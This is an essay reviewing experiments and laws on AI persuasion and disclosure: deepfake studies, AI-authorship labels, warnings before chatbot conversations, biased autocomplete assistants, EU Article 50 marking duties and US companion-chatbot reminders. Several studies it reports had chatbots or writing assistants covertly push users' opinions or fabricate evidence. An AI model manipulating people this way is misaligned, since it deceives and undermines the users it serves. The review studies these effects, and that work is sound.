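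In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) studied both credibility and belief. They showed 802 Austrians one of four versions of a social media post with a video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One version had a genuine clip about Christian values. The other three had a caption falsely announcing that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine, with either the same genuine clip, a misleading edit that used real audio from other interviews, or a deepfake with a voice imitator. Ratings in the table are averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

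| Video | How credible the post was | Belief that she favors Christian refugees | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Misleading edit, false caption | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake, false caption | 2.37 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

Viewers trusted the deepfake least by a wide margin, but they still believed its claim more than people who had seen the genuine clip, and thought less of von der Leyen. Differences in credibility did not account for the false belief, which is better evidence that belief did not depend on trusting the video than the averages alone. But the claim also appeared in the caption, so viewers could have dismissed the footage and believed the caption. The deepfake also shifted only one of the four false beliefs that the researchers measured, by about half a point.

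Fact-checks worked better in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), in which 2,085 people saw fakes that implicated an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The fake videos hurt viewers' attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, but a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm and in some cases eliminated it.

One difference is that Dan's politician was fictitious. Participants had no reason to dislike him except the scandal, and a journalist had cleared him of that. They already had years of associations with Pelosi and Buma, which a refutation that repeats the offending statement may revive. Dan's fact-check may also have told people that the politician was innocent as well as that the video was false, which the warnings about Carter and Whittaker did not. That would fit the idea that a correction works better when it replaces the claim with something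 else. Comparing a bare warning with a full exoneration on the same video would be more informative than comparing separate studies.

### Video compared with text

Dan's experiment is also some of the better evidence that video is more powerful than text, since the same scandals did little damage as text alone. Crudely edited videos did as much harm as deepfakes, so the advantage came from video in general, not from AI. Other researchers who looked for this advantage have mostly not found it, or have found it only for some outcomes.

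For *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2025), a first-year undergraduate made political deepfakes with tools that anyone can find online. The researchers showed 443 people in Ireland true stories alongside an invented scandal about one of two leading politicians, Simon Harris or Mary Lou McDonald, as video, audio or text. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* that 6% of those who read the text later claimed to remember the event, compared with 14% for audio or video and 25% for a better deepfake that the student made with a paid service.

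The best deepfake far outperformed text on memory, but the results on voting were mixed. Murphy and colleagues report that deepfakes reduced voting intentions by up to 20% in some cases. Hedrih gives larger figures for Harris, with a drop of 23% for the paid video and the largest drop, 31%, for audio alone. Willingness to vote for McDonald didn't change. The paper concludes overall that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than simple text.

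When the researchers asked participants which stories were false, more than three-quarters picked out the fake one, although a third also flagged a true one. The researchers then explained the deception, and in a follow-up with 300 people they found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. The full explanation may have worked where a warning in advance had not, or the week that passed may have helped, but the design doesn't separate the two.

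Experiments on credibility have had broadly similar results. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) worked with industry partners and a professional actor to make new deepfakes of public officials, which they tested on 5,750 Americans. People found the videos about as credible as the same misinformation in text or audio. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) compared text, AI-generated still images and real videos with a misleading context among 982 Americans. Video was more credible than text on the war in Ukraine but not on the disappearance of the airliner MH370, and AI images were rarely more credible than either text or video. Fact-checks lowered credibility by about the same amount in every format.

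Ching and colleagues reviewed 22 studies, only six of which compared deepfakes with another format. Two of the six found that people rated deepfakes as more vivid and credible than text. Two others found no advantage for deepfakes on credibility, and the remaining two found none on false memories.

The evidence that video is especially influential comes from Dan's scandals, the paid deepfake in the Irish study and a minority of the older experiments. Deepfakes vary widely in quality, and a null result with a clumsy one is weak evidence about a good one. Still, most of the evidence suggests that the claim matters more than the format. If so, a label on a written message should also leave much of its influence intact. Researchers have tested this directly with arguments written by AI.

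All of these comparisons treat video as a way to deliver a claim. In the Arup fraud, video served as proof of who was making the request, and text does not prove identity as well.

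## Persuasive messages labelled as written by AI

A reader can weigh an argument without knowing who wrote it, but lawmakers have proposed labels for AI-written text, partly in the hope that readers will think harder about it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether a label makes an argument less persuasive.

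### One message with three labels

In July 2024 the researchers asked 1,601 Americans how strongly they supported one of four policies, on a scale from 0 to 100. The policies concerned geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. Everyone then read a message in favor of the policy and rated their support again. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers edited them only to correct factual errors. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message and others that a human policy expert had. The rest saw no label.

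Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points), and the message moved people 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one, a gap that could easily be chance. Ratings of the message's accuracy and intentions to share it did not differ significantly either. People had noticed the labels, since 94.6% of those with the AI label and 89.3% of those with the human label believed them. (The paper's abstract gives the higher figure for both groups.)

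The confidence interval for the AI label against no label runs from 1.73 points less persuasion to 1.96 points more, so even at the lower end the label removes only about 18% of the shift. An effect is more plausible in the comparison with the human label. Among people who believed their label, the shift was 1.82 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, just short of statistical significance, and older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. But a law requiring AI labels would leave human writing unlabeled, so Gallegos and colleagues regard the unlabeled group as the better comparison.

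The study's design may have weakened the label's effect. The label described the AI as an expert, which could reassure readers as easily as make them wary. The researchers also picked policies that few people have firm views on, to make sure the messages would persuade somebody. People might use a label more readily when they are looking for a reason to reject the message.

### Lower ratings for accuracy, but the same opinions

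A platform can tell readers that AI wrote a text, that the text may be wrong, or that it is false. Gallegos and colleagues tested only labels about a text's origin, which readers sometimes take as a hint about its accuracy.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a study of 3,861 British adults. They read an article about universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work) on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with a small "AI" icon and a sentence attributing it to ChatGPT. The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. Support for the policy hardly changed.

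Wang and colleagues used a random sample of the British public, which makes their figures more representative than those of most experiments in this field. But they measured support only after people had read an article on the subject, and no group went without one, so the study can't show how much the article persuaded anyone or whether the label reduced that effect. The accuracy result is also a little fragile, because the penalty was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. Some of the penalty may reflect unfamiliarity with the technology in mid-2024, and it may have shrunk since.

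Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared label wordings in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showing 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-generated images that fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for "Manipulated" and 0.23 for "False". In the second, a label that said the image was AI-generated and warned that it "could mislead people" lowered belief by 0.34. The plain "AI-generated" label had no detectable effect in either experiment on whether people said they would share the post.

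AI labels reduced belief in these images but did not change opinions about policy in the studies of text. A picture is evidence that an event happened only if somebody photographed the event, so learning that AI made the picture removes that evidence. Learning that AI wrote an argument for paying college athletes does not undermine the argument in the same way. The studies also measured different things, and it is easier to doubt a claim about an event than to reverse an opinion about what governments should do.

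### Conversation and fixed messages

A chatbot can respond to objections as people raise them, while a fixed message has to anticipate them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive. For both models, conversation shifted opinions by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 7 for the message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

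*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether people resist once they notice that a chatbot is trying to change their mind. In the study, 3,160 registered voters spent a month using a purpose-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for those weeks and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

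The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for the eight weeks of hidden persuasion. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation's effect is a shift of about 21 percentage points, and the hidden persuasion's is about one. People who had the open conversation rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them, and 1.28 higher on bias, than people who had chatted about autumn. The people who noticed the persuasion may not have been the ones it moved, but differences that large suggest that most of them noticed.

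The hidden version failed mainly because it contained so little argument. Four in ten people in that group saw no argument about basic income, and the relevant sentences in a typical conversation totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open version. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments like those of Hackenburg and colleagues overstate the danger to democracies, because they pay people to sit through an argument that few would choose to have. People at home can simply end the conversation. Even the restrained hidden persuasion made users slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it to a friend. Suspicion may therefore protect people more by making them leave than by helping them resist persuasion while they stay.

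### Warnings before a conversation

A warning about motive protects people more than an author label does. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued against their views on housing or another political question. Some first read a paragraph explaining that language models can be confident and wrong, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

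The warning cut the change in opinion by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). Without a warning, people moved by about 8 points out of 100, so warned people still moved by roughly 4. In the second of the two experiments, some participants also learned which way the AI would argue, but this made no significant difference. The generic warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the fuller one by 3.5. Perhaps people could tell from the AI's first reply which way it would argue.

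The warning was close to a best case, because participants had to see it immediately before the conversation. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, which suggests that the doubt was mostly limited to what people had been warned about. They didn't test whether warned people also resisted a chatbot that was right.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it while sticking to the truth. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a leading politician from that party.

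The warning cut the correction by 28%. Among people who had held their mistaken belief strongly, the share who completely reversed it fell from 34% to 22%. Transcripts show that warned participants wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, but they still moved about three-quarters as far as people without a warning. In this case that was fortunate because, according to economists, the chatbot was right. Someone who hears only that a source is biased has no way to tell which of its claims to believe.

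### Writing with a biased assistant

Persuasion is harder to notice when it comes as help with one's own writing. Cornell researchers Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman and colleagues studied this in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or felons should be allowed to vote. Some had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their text, with suggestions the researchers had biased toward one side.

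The writers' own opinions moved toward the assistant's side. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale, which also appeared among the roughly 30% of writers who accepted none of the suggested words. Most participants didn't realize the assistant was biased. According to the abstract on beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, similar suggestions had less influence when people read them as fixed text.

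The researchers also told some participants about the bias, either before they wrote or afterward, and neither warning reduced the shift. This contrasts with the halving that Orchinik and Rand found. One possible reason is that a warned person can see which arguments are the chatbot's and discount them, while a writer who has spent ten minutes building an essay around an idea can't easily separate the part that came from the suggestions. Naaman described an earlier version of the experiment in similar terms in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023): "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded." The experiments don't test this explanation separately, and it fits less well for the people who rejected every suggestion.

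The shift on one essay is small, and nobody has shown that it changes a vote. Naaman worries about the effect at scale. He told Science News, in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to swing a close election.

### A disclaimer, a debunking, or both

ChatGPT displays the disclaimer "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), which preceded the fake-witness experiments, tested this disclaimer. In the first of two experiments, 603 Americans read either an unrelated article or a one-sided case for trickle-down economics (the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone). ChatGPT had written the case, with some editing, and it appeared under the name of either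 ChatGPT or a made-up human, Alex Kennedy. Participants then rated statements about the economy, to measure how much they relied on the article.

Some people who saw ChatGPT's name also saw the disclaimer after the article. Others first read a passage explaining why AI can be biased or wrong. In the second experiment, with 620 people, the researchers added fake experts and invented statistics to the article. They also added a debunking after the article, a short notice that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading, with a summary of criticisms of the theory.

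The paper doesn't report what share of the article's influence each notice removed, but its test statistics allow an estimate. With groups of equal size, the square root of the statistic *F* is proportional to the gap between two groups' average scores. In the second experiment, *F* was 37.5 for the comparison between people who read the article and people who read the unrelated one, and 7.0 for the comparison between people who read the article with and without the debunking. The debunking therefore removed about √7.0 / √37.5, or 43%, of the article's effect. The same calculation gives the other figures.

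| Notice | When people saw it | Effect removed, Experiment 1 | Effect removed, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes | After | 10% | – |
| Passage on why AI can be biased or wrong | Before | 11% | 30% |
| Debunking of the article | After | – | 43% |
| Passage and debunking | Before and after | – | 76% |

Only the debunking and the combination had statistically significant effects. Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the article's influence, because the group that received both no longer differed detectably from people who had read the unrelated article. Their statistical test supports that conclusion over a remaining effect by only about two to one, so the quarter of the influence that appeared to remain may be real.

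The passage on AI's faults comes closest to testing what stated skepticism does. In both experiments, people who read it reported less trust in AI-generated information but relied on the AI's article about as much as before. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers had become warier but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. The strong effect of combining the passage with the debunking supports this explanation, since the debunking supplied some of the missing knowledge. But each group had only about 100 people, so these results don't rule out a benefit from the passage alone as large as the one Orchinik and Rand measured.

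### Is it reasonable to ignore the label?

Gallegos and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that an AI label left support for a policy unchanged. Whether that means the label failed depends on whether the readers should have been persuaded. Gallegos and colleagues take the result as a sign that policymakers need measures beyond labels, such as media-literacy education. Wang and colleagues call it encouraging, because a government could label its AI-written material without weakening its case.

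It may be reasonable to be persuaded by a message labelled as AI-written, because an argument's merit doesn't depend on its author. If paying college athletes is fair because their games earn the colleges money, it is equally fair when a chatbot points this out. Gallegos and colleagues similarly suggest that logical, fact-based writing is credible whatever its source. This defense is strong in their experiment because they had corrected the factual errors. A reader who believed the label, considered the argument and found it convincing made no obvious mistake.

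Readers of most persuasive writing also have to take facts on trust, and for those facts the author does matter, but only as much as authors differ in reliability. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-checking, 81% of their models' claims were rated accurate. Suppose a reader expects 90% from a human expert and gives each message weight in proportion to its reliability. Learning that an AI wrote the message should then reduce its effect by a tenth, or about one point of the 9.74. Gallegos and colleagues found a gap of almost exactly this size between the AI and human labels, but could not distinguish it from chance. The 90% is invented, but the example shows that a small response to the label need not mean that readers ignored it.

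This defense weakens when the author has chosen a side in advance. A model told to persuade will make the best case it can for whatever position it is given, so a good case from it is poor evidence that the position is right. The reader doesn't see the facts it left out. The same is true of a human lobbyist, so readers mainly need to know that the author was told to persuade, which an author label doesn't show. Orchinik and Rand's warning raised that possibility, and people responded to it.

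Spearing and colleagues' second experiment was a harder test because the article's evidence was false. It cited a Professor Michael Roberts, whose research had supposedly shown that tax incentives raised innovation and patent filings by 30%. Neither he nor the research existed. Readers couldn't have discovered this by thinking carefully about the argument, so the source was one of the few clues they had. Putting ChatGPT's name on the article didn't reduce its influence. In both experiments the article shifted opinions slightly more under ChatGPT's name than under Alex Kennedy's, though that could be chance. Even a passage explaining that AI tools can invent experts and statistics had no reliable effect. Here the readers' indifference to the source left them open to persuasion by false evidence, although the questionnaire measured their opinions about economic policy and not whether they believed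 in the professor.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, avoided the ambiguity of political opinion by using questions with right answers. Across five experiments, 3,132 people could answer or decline difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong. People with access to AI advice almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones made them consult the AI less and follow it less often, but they still declined much less than people without AI.

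These experiments are somewhat unfair to the participants. Someone who has found AI right most of the time is sensible to follow it on a hard question, and the researchers picked questions on which following it would lead to the wrong answer. But the participants' rise in confidence is still hard to defend, because someone who knows that AI can be wrong should stay somewhat uncertain after hearing its advice.

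Hackenburg and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the idea that people who disregard the source weigh the merits instead. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim, but the instructions that produced the most claims also lowered accuracy. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. People seem to have responded to the amount of apparent evidence, which they had little chance to check in nine minutes. Telling one model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test of whether fabrication helps, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

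A notice that a particular claim is false gives people the information they lack in these cases, though studies of video warnings suggest that the claim would still have some influence. Someone also has to check the claim first. A fact-checker can do that for an article that thousands of people will read, but a chatbot makes new claims in every conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model with web access rate 466,769 such claims after the conversations were over, and on a subset its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. A similar checker might be able to flag false claims during a conversation, but none of these experiments tried one.

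## Laws that require AI labels and chatbot reminders

Telling readers that AI wrote an argument barely changed how much it persuaded them, yet lawmakers in Europe and the United States now require such notices. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act contains the broadest rules. New York and California have narrower laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner.

### What Article 50 requires

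Article 50 gives some duties to providers, who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, and others to deployers, who use one professionally. The table is based on the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. There are exceptions for law enforcement.

| Who | Duty | Main exceptions | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot, voice agent or similar system | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | When it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
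| Provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text | Mark the output so that machines can detect it | Standard editing, source code | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Deployer of emotion recognition or biometric categorization | Tell the people exposed to it | – | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployer who makes a deepfake | Disclose that it is AI-made | Lighter duty for evident art, satire or fiction | 2 August 2026 |
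| Deployer who publishes AI text on matters of public interest | Disclose that it is AI-made | Text that a person has reviewed and a publisher takes responsibility for | 2 August 2026 |

All of these duties apply in December 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI but did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). It gave older generative systems four extra months to start marking their output. That grace period ended on 2 December, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Large companies face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. By late August the EU's AI Office had not pursued any company for misconduct, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

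The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they explain how the Commission reads the law. A chatbot provider can't rely on everyone having heard of chatbots, because people who know that AI systems exist may still not recognize one in conversation. Likewise, people who are skeptical of synthetic media in general may not suspect a specific instance of it. A website's statement that its services use AI is not enough either, because the notice has to concern the exchange the person is having. A voice agent should give the notice aloud at the start of the call. The system must also identify itself whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it. An AI agent that acts for somebody else, for instance by negotiating a contract, must name that person too.

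These rules would do a lot for someone who gets a call from an honest company's voice agent, but much less for the target of a fraud. Under the guidelines, any activity that brings a regular economic benefit is professional, so a career fraudster probably counts as a deployer. He would then have to disclose that the chief financial officer on the screen is a deepfake, though nobody expects him to. A private person who posts a deepfake on social media without earning anything from it has no duty to label it.

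### The code of practice

The provider's duty to mark output is more promising against people who won't label anything, because the software adds the mark. Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) summarizes the commitments in a voluntary code on how to do this. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that more than 180 organizations had signed the code by early August. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply.

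Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act, the guidelines and the code, reports that signatories must mark images, audio and video in two ways, with digitally signed metadata (information about origin stored in the file) and with a watermark hidden in the content itself. Using both makes sense because metadata often disappears when someone takes a screenshot or a platform converts the file. Text in a chat window has no file to hold metadata, so it gets only a watermark. Text under 200 tokens, perhaps 150 words, gets no mark because it is too short to hide a signal in. The WhatsApp messages that opened the Singapore frauds would probably have been too short to mark, even if a compliant model had written them.

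Signatories must also offer a free tool that detects their marks, though they may limit detection of chat text to experts such as fact-checkers because detecting marks in text is less reliable. Deployers who sign agree to put an "AI" icon or an equivalent label on deepfakes. In a video, the label must appear at the beginning, after interruptions and at regular intervals. Audio needs a short spoken disclaimer, and long or live audio also needs reminders.

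A fraudster can avoid the marks by choosing a tool that doesn't add them. Article 50 applies to open-source systems too, but anyone who runs a model on their own computer may be able to switch off the watermark. In comments on the code's second draft, the human rights organization WITNESS (2026) objected that determined spreaders of disinformation would face "zero friction". It proposed that developers build marking into a model during training and that the websites hosting models make sure it stays there.

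### Companion chatbots in New York and California

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026, according to LexBlog. Both require reminders at least every three hours, but they differ in who must receive them.

New York requires that every user of an AI companion be told they are not communicating with a human. Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), the notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Someone who talks to a companion from eight in the evening until one in the morning would get two notices, while someone who has ten short chats in a day might get one. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but the law gives users no right to sue, according to the law firm Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI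 Companions Are Now in Effect*.

California's SB 243 requires chatbot operators to notify users if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It requires repeated reminders only for users the operator knows to be minors. Operators must tell these users that they are talking to AI and then, at least every three hours, remind them that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human, according to the text of the law in LegiScan's *CA SB243*. An earlier version of the bill, which the committee also analyzed, would have required reminders for everyone.

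An adult who knows that her companion is software is therefore entitled to reminders in New York but not in California. The law firm Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) suggests that Californian companies may want to give the notice anyway, because they could face civil claims and the law doesn't explain how to apply the "reasonable person" test.

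The EU sets no interval for reminders. The European Commission considers one prominent notice enough in most cases, with periodic reminders where the risk is greater, such as with children, people in emotional distress or financial advice. It also warns about "banner blindness", in which people stop seeing a notice that appears too often.

### The assumption that people who know can discount

The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) states that the main purpose of the European rules is to help people recognize AI so that they can "make informed decisions and better protect themselves from misinformation or deception." In terms of the four steps, the rules give people a fact that might produce doubt, then depend on that doubt to survive the exchange, change their judgment and change what they do.

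The best evidence for this assumption comes from sales calls. In a 2019 study, Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a call from either a chatbot or a human salesperson. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as proficient salespeople. When chatbots said at the start of the call that they were chatbots, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers became curt with them and saw them as less knowledgeable and less caring.

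The notice had a very large effect on what customers did, far larger than any effect in the studies of labeled text. One difference is that a person who gets an unwanted sales call only needs an excuse to hang up. The notice put customers off talking to a machine, but it didn't help them judge the offer, since the chatbot was as good at the job as a competent human. If the call had been a fraud, that reluctance would have been enough to protect them.

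Fraudulent callers won't disclose that they are using an AI voice. But if all honest companies do, a listener who can tell that a voice is synthetic will have reason to be suspicious when it claims to be human. Most of the people who gave away a secret in the Lisbon experiment said they had suspected an AI early on, and they might have reacted differently if they had been used to companies disclosing their AI callers.

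### Aims that don't depend on doubt

Some purposes of these laws, such as consent, don't depend on labels making anyone more skeptical. Someone might tell a human counselor things that she would never type into a company's software, and a notice before her first sentence lets her decide whether to confide, as long as she sees it. The notice serves this purpose even if she then confides in the chatbot as freely as she would have in a person.

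Laws can hold publishers and chatbot operators accountable without relying on labels. A publisher of AI text on public affairs can leave out the label if a competent person has reviewed the substance, not just the spelling, and somebody accepts legal responsibility for publishing it. California requires companion chatbot operators to publish their procedures for dealing with talk of suicide and to report each year how many users they referred to crisis services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

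The hidden marks are partly for machines. A platform could scan every upload for a watermark, and a fact-checker could test a suspicious clip, without relying on what any viewer noticed. A mark is good evidence that a clip is synthetic, but a missing mark is only weak evidence that it is real. Suppose 10% of the clips a fact-checker receives are fake, 70% of the fakes carry a mark, and no real clips do. An unmarked clip then has about a 3% chance of being fake (0.03 / 0.93). If only 30% of fakes carry a mark, the chance is about 7%, not much lower than the 10% before the check.

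Labeling rules also make some cases easier to prove. Without them, a regulator who wants to punish a company for a deceptive deepfake has to show that the deepfake deceived people, whereas a missing label is fairly simple to prove. Companies may benefit too. Amy Worley, a data protection officer at Berkeley Research Group, told Axios that watermarking can serve as a defense in litigation.

### Why knowing it is a machine may not be enough

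New York legislator Alex Bores defended the state's chatbot reminders in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He said that people who know they are talking to an AI still begin to respond to it as they would to a person, and that a reminder interrupts this process. People noticed this tendency long before language models existed.

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. Without understanding what the user typed, it looked for keywords and rearranged the sentence into a reply, so a remark about being unhappy might come back as a question about it. In a 1976 book, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He was dismayed that such a simple program could affect normal people so strongly.

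Weizenbaum's famous story about his secretary is only an anecdote, and he told it as a critic of how people use computers. She may have wanted him to leave because she wanted privacy, as people do when they write in a diary, even though they don't think the diary understands them.

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford, looked for the tendency in experiments. In the best-known one, students worked through a lesson on a computer and then rated its performance on the same computer, on a different computer, or on paper. Those who used the same computer gave more positive ratings, as people do when they rate someone who is present. Afterward, they denied that they would ever be polite to a machine.

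Nass and Youngme Moon explained such results as mindless behavior. A computer that uses words, takes turns and fills a role such as teacher gives enough social cues to trigger habits people learned with each other, which they follow without asking whether they fit. If that is right, the students had no false belief for a label to correct. In another experiment, published in 2000, Moon found that people revealed more intimate things to a computer that had first shared details about itself, such as how rarely anyone used its full processing power.

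Later studies have cast doubt on the politeness result. Mikael Goldstein and colleagues reported in 2002 that people were not polite to small handheld computers. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original experiment with desktop computers in 2023 and found no politeness effect. She suggests that people treat a technology socially while it is new to them and stop as they get used to it.

Her explanation suggests that people could get used to chatbots too, but this may take much longer. A desktop tutor from the 1990s followed a script, while a modern companion chatbot remembers the user's day and answers in a warm voice. The original finding that people were polite to the tutor, and the later failure to find that politeness, are therefore both weak evidence about how people respond to modern companions.

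### What reminders do

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that mandatory reminders that users are talking to a chatbot may be ineffective or even harmful. Laestadius said in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that it would be a mistake to expect much from reminders for users who "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". These users already know what a reminder would tell them.

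The researchers argue that reminders could harm people who turn to a chatbot because they are lonely, since being told again that their companion is not human could make them feel more alone. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Campos-Castillo also mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. Presumably the fear is that a reminder could strengthen such a wish by stressing the distance between the person and the chatbot.

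This is an opinion article, and the evidence that reminders cause harm is thin. One tragic message shows what a vulnerable person was thinking, but not how a reminder would have affected them, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't claim that it does. According to Michigan State University (2026), they think reminders can be useful in some contexts and call for research on how to word them and how they affect emotional dependence.

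Related experiments give a mixed picture, which depends on what the reminder is meant to prevent.

**Attachment.** In nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, which Matan Rubin and colleagues published in 2025, people rated the same AI-written replies as more empathetic when they thought a human had written them. Reminders might therefore weaken users' attachment to a chatbot, as Bores hopes, by making its replies less comforting, which is also what Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear for lonely users. But people do become attached to software even when they know what it is. Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people knowingly use ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025, and those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

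Reminding users that a companion chatbot is not human could encourage them to confide in it, since a machine doesn't judge or gossip. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues had people answer personal questions from an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid to disclose things, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person was controlling it. In a 2018 study by Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner, 98 people talked about their feelings or about neutral facts with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person. Talking about feelings helped them as much when they believed the partner was a chatbot as when they believed it was a person. Users who worry about privacy would learn more from a notice about who stores the conversation than from such a reminder.

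Disclosure can also increase trust in AI. *See, trust, and interact*, an eye-tracking study of high-school students, found that a simple disclosure raised their trust in AI bots and lowered their trust in news. More detailed disclosure slightly reduced trust in the bots. A student who wants help with an equation may well trust a bot more because it is labeled as AI.

None of these experiments repeated a reminder during a long conversation, which is what the state laws require. Most compared people who believed different things from the start. A reminder tells people something they already believe, so its effect, good or bad, is probably smaller. The reminder may still interrupt someone who has been talking for three hours, but California's advice to take a break would do the same even if it didn't mention AI.

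The interval between reminders has little to do with when people are in danger. The fraudulent calls in Lisbon lasted less than two minutes on average, and a chatbot user might make her most important decision ten minutes into a conversation. The EU's rule that a system must identify itself when someone seems confused at least ties the notice to a moment when it could matter.

### Do people see the labels?

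Researchers usually make sure that participants in their experiments see the label. Tech Policy Press's *AI disclosure labels risk becoming digital background noise* argues that regulators treat labeling as a formality, although a label helps only people who notice it, understand it and draw the right conclusion.

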